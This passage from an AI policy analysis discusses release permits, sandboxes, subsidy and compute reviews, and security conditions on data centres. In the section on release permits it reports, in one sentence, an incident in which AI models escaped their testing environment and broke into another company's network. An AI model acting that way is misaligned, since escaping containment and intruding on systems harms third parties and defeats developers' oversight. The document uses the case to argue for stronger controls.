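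The threshold protects the public less well as algorithms improve. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of progress, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations in September 2025 using about 1.25 × 10^25 operations two years later. They could then release equally capable models without any test. Under the bill, the department could change the threshold only if Congress passed a resolution approving the new one.

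Approval also applies to a particular version, while developers often update their models and connect them to new tools. The American AI Security Act deals with this by requiring a new review after a substantial change. But if each review took 30 days, a developer that made a substantial change every two months would have a version under review half the time. A narrow definition of "substantial" would avoid this but could miss a series of small changes that together made the model much more dangerous. Regulators could approve a range of updates in advance, as the EU will for high-risk systems, and keep the power to suspend a model that goes outside that range.

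The largest gap in release permits is that they don't cover internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network. A permit for public release would not have prevented this, because the harm happened before any application for release. Strict release rules could make such incidents more likely by encouraging developers to keep their most capable models in-house, where they can still write code and help build the next model.

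The Hawley–Blumenthal bill partly covers this gap. A company becomes a covered developer when it starts a large training run, so officials could ask for its weights long before release and fine it if it refused. The officials could not stop the company from using the model internally, though emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could. A more complete permit would require developers to pass tests before giving a new model access to their own code, the internet or other systems, whether or not they planned to sell the model.

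### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company can test a product under relaxed rules. The regulator limits the number of users or the length of the trial, watches the results and can stop the trial. Britain's financial regulator opened an early sandbox in 2016. It received 146 applications for the first two rounds and accepted 50, and 41 of those firms went on to test their products.

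Utah uses the same approach for AI. In January 2026 the state announced a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews routine prescriptions. Doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system can act alone. The trial gives officials evidence from real patients, which a laboratory test cannot provide, and the doctors' reviews limit the harm from early mistakes.

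The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes and gives small firms priority access to them. A company that follows its agreed sandbox plan in good faith will not face administrative fines, but it must still pay for damage it causes to others. This division is sensible because the company can report a failure to its supervisor without being fined and still has a financial reason to prevent accidents.

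Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would be much broader. It would let the White House exempt AI companies from federal rules for two years at a time, up to ten years in total. Ten years is far longer than a trial normally needs and would cover many generations of models. An exemption should end, or at least be reviewed again by the regulator, when the company replaces the model that officials agreed to test.

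Sandboxes can help newcomers, since supervisors guide them through rules that large firms have lawyers to interpret. But officials who have spent a year helping a company may become reluctant to fail its product. Publishing the results of every trial, including the failures, would make this reluctance easier to detect.

Limiting the number of users works well when the harm grows with that number. If a system makes a serious error in one prescription in 10,000, a trial with 250 renewals will probably hurt nobody, though it will probably miss the error too. Limiting users does little to reduce the risk when a single user could cause a disaster. A model that can attack a power grid or help make a pathogen is dangerous even with ten customers, so a sandbox for it would also have to control what it can access, who can use it and where its weights are stored.

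## Reviewing these policies for unintended effects

Governments already review many of their subsidies, leases and purchases, either before or after committing to them. The reviewers mostly look for wasted money, unfair competition or environmental damage. They seldom ask whether a policy makes AI models easier to misuse or steal, makes them harder to control, or encourages developers to race.

### What existing reviews examine

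| Review | Main questions | AI risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| US environmental review | Effects on land, water, air and communities | None |
| State evaluations of tax breaks | Investment, jobs and lost revenue | None |
| Checks before AI purchases | Harm from the buyer's own use of a system | Some misuse by the buyer |
| UK subsidy control | Need, size and effect on competition | None by name |
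| EU State aid control | Effect on competition and trade | None by name |
| UK audit of research infrastructure | Cost, delay, upkeep and use | None |
| EU gigafactory tender | Capacity, price, security and European control | Misuse and theft in part; loss of control only through the AI Act |

US federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major decisions, such as leasing land for a large data centre, before making them. They compare the proposed project with doing nothing, and a review of AI risk should do the same. But an agency can skip the detailed study if the project falls under a "categorical exclusion", a type of project that normally has no significant environmental effect. The University of Oklahoma's *AI Data Centers and Tribes* (2026) lists new exclusions among the Trump administration's measures to speed up data centres.

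Many other federal and state requirements still apply on federal land, according to Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026). *Colocating artificial intelligence data centers with energy infrastructure on Federal public lands* (2026), by government scientists Whipple, Kurth and colleagues, combines existing research with a spatial analysis to inform decisions about where to put data centres. Officials could use this work to choose an excellent site without knowing who would train models there.

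State evaluators of data centre tax breaks try to estimate how much construction the breaks caused. But in Georgia and Virginia, they looked at the effects on jobs, investment and revenue, not on AI risk.

Checks before AI purchases address AI risk more directly. US agencies must test AI before using it in ways that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, and Britain's National Audit Office promises in *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026) to help public bodies use AI safely, ethically and transparently. Both concern the government's own use of AI. A benefits office might check whether a model wrongly rejects claims, but it would have little reason to check whether someone could steal the model from its developer.

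### Subsidy control in Britain and the EU

British public bodies must assess each subsidy against seven principles in the Subsidy Control Act 2022, as Freeths' *Subsidy Control Assessments* (2026) explains. They must show, for example, that the subsidy will change what the recipient does and is no larger than necessary. Subsidies most likely to distort competition also go to the Subsidy Advice Unit, part of the Competition and Markets Authority. The public body must wait for the unit's report but does not have to follow it, according to the law firm CMS.

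In August 2026 the unit wanted the culture department to explain why the uncertainty behind a proposed subsidy was a market failure and not normal commercial risk (CMA, 2026). The same question would be useful when a data centre builder claims that private lenders are too cautious. But the unit's compulsory reports cover only 4% of the subsidies and schemes on the government's database, although these are the larger ones (CMA's *Analysis of SAU reports*).

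The seventh principle of the UK's Subsidy Control Act requires a subsidy's benefits to outweigh its negative effects. It names effects on competition, investment and trade in particular but does not exclude other harms, so a public body could already count a higher risk of AI model theft. Parliament has also written extra principles for energy and environmental subsidies and could do the same for large compute subsidies.

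Britain has no regulator that can prohibit a subsidy, and *Does the UK Subsidy Control Regime have an Effective Enforcement Mechanism?* finds that challengers face inadequate public information and a high legal bar. The EU has stronger powers, since its State aid rules generally prohibit subsidies that could distort competition unless an exemption applies or the European Commission approves them. However, the Commission uses its powers to protect competition and trade, so a subsidy could be allowed even if the recipient guarded its models badly.

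The CMA also has to review how well the Act works and how it affects competition and investment (*Monitoring and reporting on subsidy control*). Its first review, in June 2026, found that the system was largely achieving its aims, according to Local Government Lawyer. The government then rejected calls for an independent body to review subsidies before public bodies award them (Beattie, 2026). The next review covers the three years to March 2029, during which training compute will grow 64-fold if it keeps doubling every six months.

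### Reviews of public compute

The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, found in *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026) that officials had been too slow to replace Britain's ageing public supercomputers. ARCHER2, the national supercomputer, was due to close at least 13 months before its successor started. None of the report's key findings concerns misuse, theft or loss of control. The auditors discuss rivalry with other countries mainly as a reason to build faster.

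The EU has put more risk checks into its gigafactory programme. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires operators to screen everyone who wants to use the machines, including customers of any cloud company that rents part of the capacity. Each gigafactory will have a public governance body, and foreign organisations that raise security concerns will need its approval to get access. Sensitive work, such as defence-related research, needs stronger protection, and the whole project must comply with the AI Act. Officials will score bids partly on their screening and security plans.

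The screening should help against hostile users and some forms of theft, but it mainly concerns who the users are, not what they train. The tender also requires technical audits before a gigafactory starts service and when it expands, but these are meant to confirm that the facility is ready, not that its users' models are safe.

The EU will also collect data on how people use the machines. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026) requires operators to submit a yearly audit report and data on the EU's share of the computing time. That share corresponds to at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, so the report could leave out most of the machines' use.

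The regulation also allows the EU to give free computing time to projects developing open frontier models, which the developers must make widely available. A yearly report would come too late to prevent harm from such a model, because nobody can recall its weights once they are released. The EU would need to assess the risks before training and again before release.

None of these reviews measures whether a working compute programme has raised or lowered AI risk. Heim and Anderljung discussed that question in their 2022 advice to the UK government, but the programme was still a proposal, so they had no results to evaluate.

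### Proposals for better reviews

Several authors want governments to publish more about their requirements. Tillipman and De Mooy would make the standards for frontier models public while keeping the test questions secret. Kim and Kesari propose fact sheets that would give state buyers more information about each AI system. Such information helps only if it is complete and comparable, which the information in Britain's subsidy database is not.

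Expiry dates would force officials to review a policy, as Kim and Kesari's short contracts would force them to review AI purchases. The National Audit Office suggests staged funding to give UKRI more flexibility in managing research infrastructure projects. A government could fund compute the same way, paying for half of a cluster first and the rest once the operator had passed a security test.

Other proposals attach conditions to public land. The Institute for Progress wants security standards in return for power and permits. The AI Now Institute would instead bar federal agencies from leasing land to private AI data centres (*No Private Data Centers on Federal Land*). If that is impossible, it wants Congress to impose enforceable conditions, including public ownership (*Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*). Public ownership would make inspections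 easier but would also give the government a financial reason to keep a badly run site open.

In a March 2026 letter, KI Bundesverband (2026) and another German AI association asked for a compulsory assessment, before the EU awards gigafactory contracts, of whether a project would become dependent on large non-European cloud companies. They would exclude any bid in which such a company had a dominant position. The associations represent European firms that would gain from this rule, but the question is still a good one because the tender requires a European-controlled company to lead each project, yet exempts foreign cloud companies from many of its rules on European control when they run capacity they rent.

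Public compute programmes also need independent evaluation. The EU's yearly report comes from the operator, so its value will depend on who does the audit. In Britain, UKRI has not issued specific guidance on monitoring the performance of research infrastructure, but the National Audit Office praises a quarterly reporting form that one of UKRI's research councils developed. A similar form for compute could record how many GPU hours went to safety research and how many projects officials refused because of the risks those projects posed. An outside evaluator could then check a sample of the projects.

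### What a sound review needs

A review needs a baseline, recorded before the policy starts. For a compute subsidy, this would include the recipient's security, its safety spending and the compute it already has. Officials should also write down their forecasts then. In 2021, a business case for upgrading a British research aircraft rated the project "very low risk" before anyone had done detailed feasibility studies. UK Research and Innovation later decided to retire the aircraft, having spent £46 million of the £49 million budget.

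Reviewers also have to estimate what would have happened without the policy. Suppose ten data centres accept security conditions in return for public land, and the number that can resist a test break-in rises from four to eight. Over the same period, the number rises from four to six among ten similar data centres on private land. The conditions then account for about two of the four additional secure centres. This estimate could still be too high, because companies that already planned to improve their security are more likely to accept the conditions.

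The indicators should measure risk rather than activity. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report counts 38 of 50 promised actions as complete, but this count doesn't measure whether the new computing capacity has made AI safer. Useful security indicators would include the share of model copies stored on approved machines and how quickly staff notice a test intruder.

Finally, someone must be able to change the policy, and the review should name that person or body and specify which results would lead to a smaller grant, stricter terms or a pause. The review also has to come early. The accountancy firm Grant Thornton argues in *The Subsidy Control Act, three years on* that early assessments are more likely to improve a subsidy's design, while late ones can only justify it. Reviewers need to ask some questions repeatedly. President Biden, for example, ordered yearly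 reviews of computing safeguards on military sites.

### Illustration: a 500-megawatt data centre on public land

In this invented case, an infrastructure company leases federal land for 30 years and builds a 500-megawatt data centre. One frontier developer rents 80% of the chips and a cloud company rents the rest. The agency that owns the land runs some of its own services there. The lease has no conditions on model security or testing. Without the lease, the company would have opened a similar data centre on private land six months later.

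The EU tender expects 120 megawatts to support at least 75,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, and 150 megawatts to support 100,000. At those ratios, 500 megawatts would support about 320,000. If they worked at the rate assumed earlier for Isambard-AI, they could perform 10^26 training operations in about nine days. Opening six months earlier would provide:

320,000 chips × 4,380 hours ≈ 1.4 billion chip-hours

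That is enough for about 20 training runs of that size. After the date when the private data centre would have opened, the lease no longer adds to the total supply of compute, although it still affects who has access and on what terms.

| Route to risk | Likely direction of risk | Evidence to collect | Condition that could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and timing of compute | Up if the safety tax is high, down if it is low | Likely opening dates of other sites, recorded before the award | No training until the site passes a security inspection |
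| Who holds the compute | Up, because one developer gets most of it | Chip-hours used by each tenant | 5% of chip-hours for independent safety researchers |
| Spending on safety | Uncertain | Each developer's total safety compute before and after | A minimum for total safety compute |
| Protection of models | Up, because there is another place to steal from | Results of unannounced break-in tests | The same security standard for every copy of a model trained there |
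| What the government can see | Slightly down, because it knows the site but not the models | Names of large tenants and their largest training runs | A testing agreement with every large tenant |
| Dependence on suppliers | Up, because the agency relies on its own tenant | Time needed to move public services in a drill | A working backup at another company's site |

The 5% for safety researchers would come to about 140 million chip-hours a year, nearly three times what Isambard-AI could supply. The developer and the cloud company would lose some capacity, so the agency might have to accept a lower rent. The security inspection could also delay training, which would probably reduce risk if the safety tax were high but might slow useful safety work if the tax were low.

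The agency should not add the six results together, because a good backup does not make up for models that are easy to steal. It could set a minimum for each route and decide in advance what happens if the site falls short. For example, it could forbid new training runs after a failed break-in test until the developer fixes the problem.

The agency would have to ask for the evidence when it invited bids. At Paducah, the Energy Department judged proposals on technology, finances and plans for permits, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE seeks proposals for AI data centers at Paducah*. An auditor looking for public spending might also overlook such a project. The department's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers* offered leases at Oak Ridge for projects that applicants would fund entirely themselves, so the public contribution was the land and the time it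 saved.

A department can easily change its plans before it signs a lease. By August 2026, the Energy Department had stopped accepting private data centre proposals for Oak Ridge (Hellbender Press, *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, 2026).

### Delay, secrecy, measurement and capture

The risk review can be short, and much of it can take place during construction. Officials may still object that another review would delay projects already running late, and Britain's slow replacement of ARCHER2 shows that delays harm researchers. Britain's science department now expects the main part of a business case to fit on 12 pages, with supporting details in annexes, and a risk review could be similarly brief. The EU's gigafactory operators have up to 18 months between signing a contract and starting service, which is enough time for a security test. The test should delay the opening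 only if the site fails.

Companies may also refuse to show reviewers their training plans or security weaknesses, because a leak would help competitors and thieves. Reviewers with security clearance could examine the details on the company's premises and take no copies. They could then publish the standard they used, how many sites they tested and how many failed. Outsiders would still have to trust the reviewers' judgement, so a legislative committee should be able to question the reviewers in private.

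Measurement is harder to defend. Ten data centres operating for three years without a theft would prove little. Even if each site had a 9.5% chance of theft every year, there would be a 5% chance of no thefts in that time, and some thefts might also go unnoticed. Test break-ins provide evidence sooner, but they show only how well a site resists the methods the testers try. Governments already make decisions with this kind of uncertainty. UKRI, for example, chooses research projects mainly by expert judgement rather than cost-benefit ratios, because the benefits are so hard to predict. It could treat AI risk in the same way.

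The reviewers may also become too close to the companies. Few people know how to test frontier models, and many work for the developers or hope to. The National Audit Office has seen a similar problem in public projects, where costs are more likely to rise if sponsors have a vested interest in getting the money. Companies could pay for their own reviews through a common fund, but a body that answers to the legislature should choose the reviewers. That body should also require reviewers to disclose their financial interests and wait before taking a job with a company they have reviewed. If reviewers published their forecasts at the start, outsiders could later see who had been too generous.
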